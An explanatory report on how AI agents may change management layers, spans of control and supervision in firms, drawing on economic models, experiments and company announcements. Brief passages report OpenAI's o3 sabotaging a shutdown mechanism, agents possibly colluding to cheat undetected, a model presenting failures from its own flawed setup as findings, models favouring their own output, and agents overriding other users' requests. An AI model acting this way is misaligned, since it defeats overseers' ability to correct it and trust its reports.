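| Level | Cost of a person | Cost of an agent | Saving | Feasibility, case A | Index, case A | Feasibility, case B | Index, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
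| Head of the firm | 220 | 76 | 144 | 0.2 | 29 | 0.1 | 14 |
| Department heads | 169 | 66 | 103 | 0.7 | 72 | 0.3 | 31 |
| Team leaders | 130 | 58 | 72 | 0.8 | 58 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Front-line staff | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 1.0 | 50 |

Department heads are the most exposed in case A and front-line staff in case B, although the costs are the same in both. Middle managers are the most exposed in the model only if feasibility improves quickly just below the top and slowly further down. Banerjee and colleagues assume this pattern rather than derive it, and they describe their results as conditional statements, not forecasts. The paper therefore explains why middle managers could be the most exposed, but gives no evidence that they will be.

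Their result on flattening also depends heavily on the assumption that a firm with AI can always remove a layer without raising its costs if it has more layers than it would have chosen without AI. This assumption rules out the possibility that AI could lead a firm to add layers.

In Banerjee and colleagues' model, when front-line staff and an agent can all do a task, the agent becomes cheaper than an expert before it becomes cheaper than a beginner, because experts cost more. Amodei expects AI to replace beginners first, because it reaches their level of ability before it reaches an expert's. The two claims are compatible, because the model compares costs only among those who can already do the task.

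### Whether agents need supervision of their own

Both models represent an agent only as a cost or a saving. Managers of people also have to deal with subordinates' own interests, and Hadfield and Koh consider whether managers of agents would have the same problem. They note that agents could in principle remove two reasons for having managers. Most people dislike work to some degree, so firms monitor them, whereas developers could train agents that have no reason to shirk. Agents can also pass information to one another almost instantly, while people communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words. If agents have both advantages in practice, firms could grow much larger without adding supervisors.

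Hadfield and Koh see several obstacles. Developers cannot spell out everything they want from an agent, just as an employment contract cannot cover every situation, so nobody can be sure which goal the agent has ended up with. In experiments they cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Agents that work together may also find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. A firm would then still need monitoring, but of a kind few of today's managers have learned to do.

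Copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes. Two people who each independently miss 10% of the errors in a document together miss only 1%, but if two copies of an agent miss the same 10%, the second check catches no further errors. A firm that replaces several supervisors with copies of one system could therefore lose more oversight than a comparison of individual error rates suggests.

Who should make the final decision depends partly on such error rates. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Zhong in which each decision-maker in a chain can correct existing errors or add new ones. The one with the highest ratio of correction rate to new-error rate should go last. Suppose a person corrects 30% of errors and adds errors to 5% of correct cases, while an agent corrects 60% and adds errors to 20%. The person's ratio is 6 and the agent's is 3, so the person should go last, even though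 the agent corrects more errors. If half of all cases start out wrong, this order leaves 24.5% of them wrong, compared with 27.5% in the reverse order. Hadfield and Koh expect people to be the final decision-makers for now, but don't think this is inevitable.

Responsibility is harder to hand over, because the law has no settled way to hold an agent to account. Hadfield and Koh discuss two options. Lawmakers could require every agent that enters into contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for all its actions. But few legal systems hold anyone liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and an agent's actions become harder to foresee as users give it more general instructions. Lawmakers could instead make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, but it would then need assets that a court could seize. Under the first option, the responsible person or company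 would have good reason to spend time checking the agent, and that time would be part of Farach's floor.

### Firms that adopted project-tracking software

Software took over some coordination before AI agents existed. *Jira*, *Smartsheet* and *Clarizen* let team members divide up tasks, see one another's progress and report on it without going through a manager. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* tracks the share of managers in 3,017 listed US companies between 2010 and 2019. It counts a firm as an adopter from the first year in which one of its job advertisements asked for experience with one of these tools. By that measure, the number of adopters rose from 106 in 2010 to 1,251 in 2019.

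Firms that adopt such tools tend to be larger and more profitable than others, so the researchers matched 622 adopters with 941 similar firms in the same industries that never adopted. They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences over up to four years before and after adoption. The share of managers among employees moved in parallel in both groups before adoption, then fell by 0.81 percentage points more in the adopting firms. That is about 3% of the average share of 25.2%, or eight fewer managers in a firm with 1,000 employees.

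The tools may have reduced the need for managers in two ways: by letting each manager supervise more people, or by letting staff coordinate among themselves. Only the second moves decisions down to the staff. After adoption, the firms' advertisements for non-managers mentioned social skills such as teamwork and negotiation about 7% more often, and used words linked to independent decision-making about 5% more often. This fits the second explanation, though advertisements show what a firm wants from new staff, not who makes its decisions.

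The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The main estimate is based on the number of managers in online career profiles divided by the number of employees in company accounts. When the researchers took both numbers from the profiles, the fall in managers' share of employees shrank to about 0.2 percentage points and was only marginally significant. When they estimated the effect from adoption that followed adoption by a firm's peers, the fall grew to 6.2 points, which is implausibly large for a project tracker. The main estimate also leaves out first-line supervisors, who do most of the day-to-day tracking. Adding the next level down roughly doubled the fall, to 1.7 points.

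Even the larger of these plausible estimates is far below Gartner's forecast that some firms will remove more than half of their middle managers. Firms mostly became less management-heavy by adding managers more slowly than other staff. Across the whole sample, the number of managers grew by 2.8% a year and the number of other staff by 4.6%. The tools in the study displayed information and left people to act on it. Agents can follow up on late work and rearrange schedules themselves, so they could have a larger effect.

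### What firms advertised for after ChatGPT

In *Skill Deprioritization*, Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) sorted the skills in job advertisements by the managerial function they serve, and compared 1,820 listed US companies with higher and lower AI exposure in the 12 months before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the less exposed firms, the more exposed firms' demand for coordination skills fell by 21.3% and their demand for skills in dividing up work fell by 23%. Demand also fell for skills in monitoring and in dealing with operational problems, and the declines grew after the release of GPT-4.

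Skills in matching people to tasks, designing incentives and resolving conflicts showed no statistically significant change. These could plausibly be the part of management that Farach assumes software cannot compress. However, the period ended in late 2023, before firms had agents that could do much work on their own. Devigili and colleagues interpret the declines as reflecting what firms expected AI to change, rather than reorganisation that had already happened. The general cutback in technology hiring at the time may also explain part of the declines.

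### Developers who needed one another less

AI can also reduce coordination work without doing that work itself. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studies *maintainers*, the people who run open-source software projects, whose code anyone can use and help improve. Besides writing code, maintainers answer users' requests, review other people's contributions and plan what to do next. They often complain that they spend too little time coding and too much managing.

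GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, launched its AI coding assistant Copilot to the public in June 2022 and gave free access to maintainers whose projects ranked above a certain cut-off in an internal ranking. The formula and the cut-off were secret, so maintainers could not aim for them, and those just above the cut-off should have been much like those just below it. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two groups, using a method called *regression discontinuity*. Their sample was 50,032 leading maintainers who had not used Copilot before, drawn from a panel of 187,489 developers. Only 16% of them used it in the first year.

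Before maintainers had access to Copilot, coding made up 44% of their recorded activity on average and project management 37%. Eastwood reports in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* that access raised the share of coding by 12.4% and cut the share of project management by 24.9%, which would bring the averages to about 49% and 28%. Collaboration with peers fell by nearly 80%. The changes were larger for less able developers and similar for employees and volunteers.

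These are shares of recorded actions, not hours, and the share of project management can fall because someone does more of everything else. But that would explain the whole fall only if all other activity had grown by about half, so the maintainers probably also did less managing.

At the time, Copilot completed lines of code and had no project-management functions. The maintainers coordinated less because they could do more on their own and had less need to consult others. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that AI could flatten hierarchies, but the maintainers they studied have neither line managers nor employees reporting to them. The study is better evidence that AI reduces the demand for coordination than that firms could operate with fewer managers. Frank Nagle, one of its co-authors, described a "retreat away from teamwork" to Eastwood and was unsure whether it was good that people no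 longer had to ask their colleagues for advice.

### When AI is the manager

Some firms and researchers have let AI assign or judge people's work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 field experiment on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in which some participants had an AI manager and others a human one. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, willingness to do such work again, or how fair they thought the management was. But people surveyed in the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

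One explanation is that people dislike the idea of being managed by software more than the experience. But online workers who do short tasks for strangers expect little from a manager, since they have no promotion to hope for and no colleagues to compare themselves with. An employee of several years might react differently to the same software. The review also reports that people feel they have lower status when an algorithm manages them, because it suggests that their work is simple. That feeling may matter more to long-term employees than to people doing short tasks.

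In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants worked on a task after hearing that an AI manager would judge them and choose the best player for a bonus. They rated the manager's fairness, leadership and competence before and after the decision, but the researchers actually awarded the bonus at random. The ratings therefore show how people react to a decision they believe an AI has made, not whether an AI can judge their work well.

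*From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports accounts from workers whose jobs involved AI in different roles, including some for whom AI set the expected course of action. These workers said that others presumed the system's assignments were correct. Contesting a single assignment did them little good, because a problem such as always getting the worst shifts shows up only over many assignments. They wanted to see the criteria and data the system used, and to have someone they could raise a pattern with. Their managers tended to see a worker who ignored the system as disrupting everyone else's work, while the workers mostly judged its instructions by their own immediate tasks.

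The workers had also used conversations with managers and colleagues to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn. Once the system assigned the work, they had fewer reasons and opportunities for these conversations. A firm that counts only the hours its managers spend assigning work would record the change as a saving. Junior staff would lose the most, because they have the most to ask.

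## How people and AI agents work in one team

Employees have less reason to talk to a manager when software assigns their work. A worker who assigns work to software takes on part of a manager's job, such as deciding what needs doing, explaining it and checking the result. According to Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, people used to work with one agent at a time on their own tasks, and are now starting to share a workspace with agents, where people set the strategy and the agents carry it out. Anthropic sells software for this, so it has an interest in the change it describes.

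Unlike a person, an AI agent doesn't need encouragement, tactful instructions or a fair share of the work. But it doesn't bring the different life experience that often makes a second person's opinion useful.

### One person and one agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people in the United States with either another participant or an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good adverts as possible for a think tank's annual report, working in a shared window with a chat panel. The agent could write and edit text, choose or generate images and send messages, but only a person could submit an advert. Nobody told the participants what kind of partner they had, though 94.5% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

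People with an agent submitted 50% more adverts each than people in human pairs. The study's totals imply about 5.8 adverts for each person with an agent and 3.8 for each person in a human pair, so a human pair made about 7.7 adverts, a third more than one person with an agent. An employer would still get more adverts per wage from the person with the agent. Ju and Aral conclude that the agent partly substituted for a second person. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the experiment did not measure how many of the 5.8 adverts a person would have made without help.

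A separate group of 1,168 people rated the adverts on a seven-point scale. Those made with an agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images, and their wording was more similar. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Adverts made with and without an agent performed about equally well. Better wording increased clicks on the adverts made with an agent by only about 1%.

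Ju and Aral's participants with an agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. The people in both groups sent about six messages per advert, but those with an agent made about 65 edits per advert, compared with roughly 370 in human pairs. More of what they wrote was instructions and planning, and less was small talk. The GitHub maintainers who got Copilot consulted one another less.

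In human pairs, people who chatted more also made more adverts. Among people with an agent, those who stuck to the task made more adverts, and better ones. Participants chose how to write to their partners, so this may be partly because well-organised people both give clear instructions and make good adverts. People also seemed to learn what to hand over to the agent. In the minutes after a participant praised the agent's work, the agent's share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points.

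The participants were strangers doing a small creative task in October 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. The models may no longer be weak with images, but their text may well still be similar, because a firm whose staff all use copies of one model still gets its wording from a single source.

### One person with AI or two people without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, worked on real product-development problems. Each person was randomly assigned to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. The AI was a chat assistant, not an agent. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI did best, though only slightly better than individuals with AI.

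Both experiments tested work that AI is unusually good at helping with, so their results may not mean that a firm needs fewer people on each project. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though creating content, such as adverts or product ideas, was a notable exception. Ju and Aral cite the same analysis for its finding that people with AI did better than people without it. Both findings can be true. Suppose an AI gets 80 cases out of 100 right and a person working alone gets 70. If the person reviews the AI's answers, corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones and mistakenly overrules 14 of the 80 right ones, they get 76 right together, which is more than the person alone but fewer than the AI alone.

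*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* cites work by Schmutz and colleagues, who found that adding AI to a team often reduces coordination, communication and trust. To counter this, the paper proposes rules under which the team uses AI together, instead of each member using it separately and merging the results at the end.

### How many agents one person can supervise

In these experiments, a person and an AI worked side by side the whole time. Once agents can work unattended, one person can supervise several. Researchers who study how people control robots measure this with *fan-out*, the time an agent works unattended divided by the human time it then needs:

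fan-out = unattended time / human time

If an agent works for two hours and then needs 15 minutes of a person's time for review and a new briefing, fan-out is 120 / 15, so the person can supervise about eight agents. The formula is like the one for a manager's span, but uses the time an agent needs from the person instead of the time a subordinate takes up.

Unreliable output lowers the number. Suppose that each time a result fails review, the person spends another 30 minutes working out what went wrong and writing a better briefing before the agent starts again. The table shows what happens as more results fail.

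| Share of results that fail | Human minutes per run | Agents one person can supervise | Accepted results in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 32 |
| 10% | 18 | 6.7 | 24 |
| 30% | 24 | 5 | 14 |
| 50% | 30 | 4 | 8 |

When half the results fail, the person can still supervise four agents but gets only a quarter as much finished work, so the number of agents a person runs can overstate how much they get done. The table's figures also depend on the person catching every failure. Someone who misses errors spends less time on each result, so they appear able to supervise more agents than a careful reviewer.

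Agents that can work for longer may raise fan-out only a little. Suppose that, of the 15 minutes a person spends on each two-hour run, five go on briefing and ten on review. If the agent instead works for eight hours on a task four times as large, briefing may still take five minutes, but review takes 40. The person then spends 45 minutes on each run, and fan-out rises only from 8 to 10.7. However long the agent works, fan-out cannot exceed 12, because every two hours of its work take ten minutes to review. To raise fan-out much further, the firm has to make review quicker.

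A person will usually supervise fewer agents than the formula allows. If several agents finish at once, some have to wait. A person who needs five minutes to remember what each agent was doing spends 20 minutes on each run instead of 15, and can supervise only six agents.

Many supervisors also have work of their own. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers. In one group, 302 workers supervised an agent that handled some of their chats, and they answered the rest themselves. The other 345 answered all their chats themselves. A worker who spends half the day on their own chats can supervise only half as many agents as the formula gives.

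Alibaba's pay rules also affected how much reason workers had to supervise the agent closely. For chats the agent could handle, workers earned money for each chat, whether or not the agent handled it. For other chats, their pay also depended on a quality bonus. A supervisor paid by volume has little reason to spend time checking the agent's answers.

### One researcher and a thousand agents

One person can direct a large number of agents when checking their work takes almost no human time. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One researcher had directed dozens of agents for 11 days, and the agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), mathematicians needed months to verify the original 129-page proof from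 1995.

Two months later, Martin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. The new proof was about a seventh as long. One agent led the other 999, a span of control no human manager could match. It could work with so many partly because the helpers claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. In early attempts at the September proof, which lacked such tools, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

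People did much of their share of the work before the agents started. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 results that the earlier team had already proved. They also cut off the agents' internet access and set up one program to check every command and file edit before it ran and another to review the agents' actions. The experiment shows what agents can do when checking their work takes almost no effort, but few tasks in an ordinary firm have a correct answer that a computer can verify.

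Software is harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than most office work, because automatic tests catch some errors but not all. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This percentage doesn't show how much time people spent, because a change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that a person largely rewrote.

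### Work that a person still has to check

The research group Epoch AI tested six AI models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average.

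Hong and colleagues stress that a result that meets 65% of the requirements is still a failed task, because someone has to find and fix each mistake. If each two-hour agent task takes a person 15 minutes to brief and review and another hour to repair, that person can supervise fewer than two agents at once. The missed requirements may also be the hardest, so meeting 65% of the requirements does not necessarily save 65% of the time.

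In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. A firm could try to save on review by having a model check other models' work, but Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

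These averages can rise without saving much human time, because people spend much less time on a task only when the results are reliable enough to accept without a full review. Epoch has reached that point with basic charts. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates it.

### When everyone has their own agents

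When team members each direct their own agents, the team also has to coordinate those agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can call on another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings, such as sharing a budget or ordering food for a group. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some stalled as the group grew. When agents shared a budget, appointing a team leader and stating priorities clearly improved the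 results. Because the users were simulated, the study cannot show how quickly real colleagues would notice and sort out such problems. But it suggests that a firm that gives every employee their own agents may still need someone to settle priorities between those agents, a job middle managers already do.

### Can new graduates supervise agents?

*Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that an executive at the bank expects new recruits to direct AI agents as soon as they start. If so, firms could give juniors fewer routine tasks without hiring fewer of them.

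This could work partly because graduates do not need experience of managing people to direct an agent. Ju and Aral's participants were recruited online from the public, and they started giving their agents instructions early in a 40-minute session. Some review is also fairly mechanical, such as running a test or comparing a figure with its source, and a careful beginner can do it as well as anyone. Ju and Aral cite several studies in which less skilled workers gained the most from AI, but those workers gained by using good output, and a supervisor also has to recognise bad output.

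Recognising bad output often takes knowledge of the work, as Xu and colleagues assume in their model. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra set up a pilot experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who had run such experiments would probably suspect the set-up, but a new graduate could easily accept the finding as real.

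Experience does not guarantee careful checking either. Ju and Aral cite studies in which people put in less effort when an AI's predictions were confident. A senior employee who reviews 30 results a day may start to skim them, while a new recruit might be more careful but know less about what to look for. None of these experiments tested this, but firms could do so by giving new graduates and experienced staff the same results, some with planted errors, and counting how many errors each group catches and how many correct results it rejects.

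The number of juniors a firm would hire depends heavily on how much of their reviewing a senior employee has to repeat. Suppose that a senior can supervise eight agents alone, as in the first row of the table, and that a junior needs 24 minutes per run and can supervise five. If the senior still spends ten minutes reviewing every result the juniors approve, the senior can cover 12 agents, which takes 2.4 juniors. The firm then pays 2.4 extra salaries for the output of four more agents, which is probably a bad deal unless it also values the training. If the juniors' reviews are good enough for the senior to check only one result in five, the senior can cover 60 agents, supervised by 12 juniors. The firm then has a good reason to hire graduates, and the senior manages 12 people.

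Job titles may make this change hard to see. If firms call graduates who supervise agents "managers", the share of managers in data based on job titles will rise, even if nobody supervises more people than before.

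## Whether firms have become flatter

Job titles and differences in measurement are among the things that make it hard to tell whether firms have become flatter. Researchers count management layers or calculate either the average span of control or managers' share of all staff, and a firm can look flatter on one of these measures and unchanged on another.

### How the measures can disagree

The firm in the earlier example has 64 front-line staff, 16 team leaders, four department heads and a head. If it turned the department heads into team leaders, so that 20 team leaders reported to the head, it would lose a management layer but have as many managers as before. If it instead kept both layers but made its teams bigger, and needed only ten team leaders and two department heads, it would have eight fewer managers, but a count of layers alone would not show the change.

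| | Original firm | Department heads become team leaders | Bigger teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, including the head | 21 | 21 | 13 |
| Management layers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Managers' share of staff | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| Average span across all managers | 4 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Average span, level by level | 4 | 11.6 | 4.5 |

The last two rows differ only in how the spans are averaged. Everyone except the head reports to one manager, so the average across all managers rises when managers' share of staff falls. But researchers typically average the spans within each level first and then average the levels, as *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* explains. By that method, the first reorganisation nearly triples the span, because the head's span of 20 counts as much as the average span of all 20 team leaders.

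### Layers inferred from résumés

US government data on employees include pay but not rank. To count the layers in 3,128 US public firms, *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) uses online résumés from 2016 to 2023 to track how people moved between jobs within each firm. If staff often move from one role to another and rarely move back, the second role probably ranks higher. If they move in both directions, the ranking is uncertain, and the paper's algorithm tends to put both roles in one layer.

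A layer here is a step on a job ladder, not necessarily a level of managers. At the investment bank Jefferies, the method put most analysts in the first layer and most associates in the eighth, because many other kinds of staff rank between them. When Ewens and Giroud included only the investment-banking roles, associates were in the third layer.

The average firm had 9.5 layers and the median firm eight. In a newer version of the paper, with 3,454 firms and 18.1 million résumés, Ewens and Giroud put the average at six. The estimated number of layers therefore depends heavily on the data and method, and comparisons between firms or years are more informative than the number itself.

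The average number of layers fell between 2016 and 2023, but much of the fall probably came from changes in which firms were in the data. Only 18% of the firms changed their number of layers, and three-quarters of the changes were increases. If ten firms have ten layers each and two new firms with four layers each join the data, the average drops from ten to nine although no firm has removed a layer.

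Ewens and Giroud then tested whether firms lose layers when they adopt AI, as the simplest knowledge-hierarchy models predict. They compared each firm with itself over time, allowing for its size and for changes common to all firms in a given year. They gauged adoption by how many of the firm's job adverts asked for AI skills, measured in four ways. On all four measures, firms had fewer layers when they advertised for more AI skills.

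The effect is small and uncertain. By the broadest measure, if AI jobs rose from none to 5% of a firm's adverts, the firm would have about 3% fewer layers, or a third of a layer fewer in a firm with 11. All four estimates are significant only at the 10% level, so if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the same firm runs from about 6% fewer layers to a fraction of a percent more. The four measures agree, but this adds little evidence because they all come from the same adverts.

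Ewens and Giroud point out that the test had little power because so few firms changed their layers, so it could also have missed a larger effect. A bigger limitation for this question is that the adverts identify firms that were hiring AI specialists, and the data end in 2023, before firms used agents widely.

### AI investment in the 2010s

An earlier study, *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022), looked at managers' share of staff. The researchers counted the AI specialists in each US public firm outside the technology sector. They first used job adverts to identify which skills go with AI. For example, 96.5% of adverts that mentioned recurrent neural networks also asked for a core AI skill, compared with 0.3% of those that mentioned Microsoft Office. They then searched résumés for the 67 terms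 most closely tied to AI.

Between 2010 and 2018, firms that added more AI specialists also shifted towards junior staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI specialists' share of staff was associated with a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the junior share and falls of about 0.8 points each in the shares of middle and senior managers. Team leaders and middle managers made up about 20% of staff, so a firm whose headcount stayed the same would have lost about 4% of them.

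However, the firms that invested in AI were mostly growing. A smaller share of managers could therefore mean that a firm hired managers more slowly than other staff, without removing any.

Babina and colleagues use "junior" for everyone who manages nobody, including people with decades of experience, so the category covers nearly 70% of employees. Their result therefore does not show that firms hired more beginners, and it is compatible with the fall in entry-level posts at adopting firms since 2023. The new staff were also better educated, and the share of employees without a college degree fell by 7.2 percentage points for the same increase in AI specialists.

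Firms that were already flat in 2010 did not later invest more in AI, which makes it less likely that flatness led to AI investment. The estimates stayed almost the same when Babina and colleagues allowed for differences in firms' size, finances, industry and location. But they could not rule out that something else, such as a new chief executive who liked both AI and lean management, caused firms both to invest in AI and to become flatter.

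The two studies are not fully independent, because Ewens and Giroud took their measures of AI adoption from Babina and colleagues' data. Both cover a period when AI in firms mostly meant specialists building prediction systems. A firm whose ordinary staff delegate work to agents may reorganise quite differently.

### Spans and manager numbers

More recent figures come from surveys and official statistics, which appear sooner but give less evidence about causes. Harter's *Span of Control*, published by the polling company Gallup in January 2026, reports that the average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024. The average had risen by nearly 50% since 2013, which implies it was just over eight that year. Roughly two-thirds of the rise had happened by 2024, before firms could have handed much management work to agents. But the increase from 2024 to 2025 was several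 times the average annual increase before then.

The median team size has stayed at five or six. Most managers still lead small teams, and 37% have fewer than five people. Harter attributes most of the latest rise in the average to an increase of two percentage points in the share of teams with 25 or more people. For example, if 2% of managers went from teams of ten to teams of 60, the average would rise by one even if every other team stayed the same. The typical manager's job may therefore have changed much less than the average suggests.

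Press coverage has sometimes exaggerated these figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, attributes them to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and writes that the number of direct reports had "nearly doubled" since 2013.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts managers but does not ask who reports to whom. In its survey of households, it counted 20.9 million people in management occupations in 2023 and 20.7 million in 2024, and their share of all workers fell from 13.0% to 12.8%. In its survey of employers, it put management's share of jobs at 7.1% in May 2024. Because the two surveys give such different shares, it makes sense to compare years only within the same survey. The 1.2% drop in the household count is too small to be good evidence that firms are widely cutting layers of management, and the figures do not cover 2025 or 2026.

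Changes in job titles can also distort these numbers, because the Bureau's management category leaves out first-line supervisors. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* summarises a Washington Post analysis of census data, which found that the number of supervisors, such as foremen and team leads, had fallen since about 2000 while the number of management positions kept growing. Economists attributed this partly to employers renaming supervisors as managers, sometimes to avoid paying them overtime.

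Layoff data have the opposite problem, because they leave out hiring. A firm that lays off 30 middle managers and then hires 30 others has as many as before. CNBC's *Middle managers are getting laid off* (2025) cites an analysis by Bloomberg and the workforce-data company Live Data Technologies, in which middle managers made up a third of all layoffs in 2023. That is well above the roughly 20% of staff that Babina and colleagues found in middle roles, though the two groups may not match exactly.

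The most widely quoted figure comes from the consulting firm Korn Ferry's *Workforce 2025* (2025), in which 41% of 15,000 employees worldwide, and 44% of those in the US, said their organisation had cut management layers. In September 2026, Korn Ferry (2026) reported from a new survey of more than 16,000 people that 42% of organisations had cut management roles over the past year.

Korn Ferry surveyed employees, so 42% is probably the share of respondents who reported a cut, not the share of organisations that made one. These shares can differ widely. Suppose that 10% of firms employ 80% of workers, and that half of these large firms cut a layer while no small firm did. Then 40% of employees would report a cut, although only 5% of firms made one. The survey also counts an employee whose company dropped one regional manager the same as one whose company dropped half its managers. It shows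 that many people have seen management shrink at their companies, but not by how much or whether AI contributed.

### Amazon, Meta and Cloudflare

Companies sometimes explain why they are cutting management layers, although they choose which reasons to publish. In a memo to staff on 16 September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked each major part of the company to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He said Amazon had added many managers and layers while growing fast, and complained of meetings to prepare for other meetings. He did not give AI as a reason in the memo.

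A division with 1,000 individual contributors and 100 managers could meet the target by turning 12 of the managers into individual contributors, without laying anyone off. If it removed managers instead, it would have to remove about 13.

In October 2025, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, wrote that the company was removing layers and bureaucracy, and argued that the speed of change in AI called for a leaner organisation. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not driven by money or, for the moment, by AI. He attributed them to culture and to the layers that Amazon had added as it grew.

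Meta's explanation has changed more. On 14 March 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would cut about 10,000 jobs and remove several layers of management, and asked many managers to become individual contributors. Many managers had only a few direct reports. Zuckerberg thought this had made sense when Meta expected to keep growing quickly and needed managers in reserve. He also expected higher interest rates to make the economy run leaner. He still wanted managers to have no more than about ten direct reports, because he considered managing each person important.

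Three years later, Lichtenberg reported that Meta's new applied AI engineering division had 50 employees for each manager, five times Zuckerberg's earlier limit. The higher ratio broke with that limit but continued the flattening. This is only one division, built around AI and probably staffed by experienced engineers, so it is weak evidence of how the rest of Meta works.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, linked job cuts to AI much more directly in May 2026. Goldman reports that Cloudflare cut about 20% of its staff while its revenue was at a record high. Prince wrote that the "vast majority" of those who left were "measurers", meaning middle managers and staff in finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition. It is unclear how many were managers. He added that the company was not trying to reduce headcount and had a record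 number of openings in areas driving growth. If Cloudflare fills them, it may end up with as many employees as before but a smaller share of managers.

These explanations may be sincere, but each can also benefit the company. Investors may reward a company that appears to be ahead in AI, while employees may accept cuts more readily if their employer blames bureaucracy instead of software. A company's stated reason is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison with similar firms that did not use AI.

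### Other reasons to remove managers

Large US firms were becoming flatter at the top long before AI agents. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) studied more than 300 of them using data from 1986 to 1999. The number of positions reporting directly to the chief executive rose, and the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell. The study covers only the top of each firm, so it cannot show whether the lower levels also became flatter.

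Competition is one possible reason. Guadalupe and Wulf later linked the flattening of large US firms to the increased competition that followed trade liberalisation. In the newer version of their paper, Ewens and Giroud also find that firms facing stronger product-market threats have flatter hierarchies. Ordinary software also contributed. In the 2010s, firms that adopted project-tracking tools reduced managers' share of staff by about 3%.

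The pandemic is a more immediate explanation for the layoffs of recent years. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, says the management cuts that began in late 2022 thinned layers that had "ballooned" in the hiring sprees of 2021 and 2022. This account fits with the fact that firms add layers when demand jumps. For example, Ewens and Giroud found that pharmaceutical companies increased their layers by about 4% relative to other firms after the pandemic began.

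The choice of starting year can decide whether a firm appears to have flattened. Suppose a firm had 100 managers among 1,000 staff in 2019, 150 among 1,300 in 2022 and 115 among 1,200 in 2025. Since 2022, it has lost 23% of its managers, and their share of staff has fallen from 11.5% to 9.6%. But compared with 2019, it has 15% more managers, and their share has hardly changed from 10%.

Higher interest rates, like the end of the hiring boom, give firms a reason to employ fewer managers. A firm that expects to double in size can justify teams of four, because each manager will have eight people once the new staff arrive. When borrowing becomes expensive and the firm scales back its plans, it can no longer justify such small teams. Zuckerberg described almost exactly this situation in his message.

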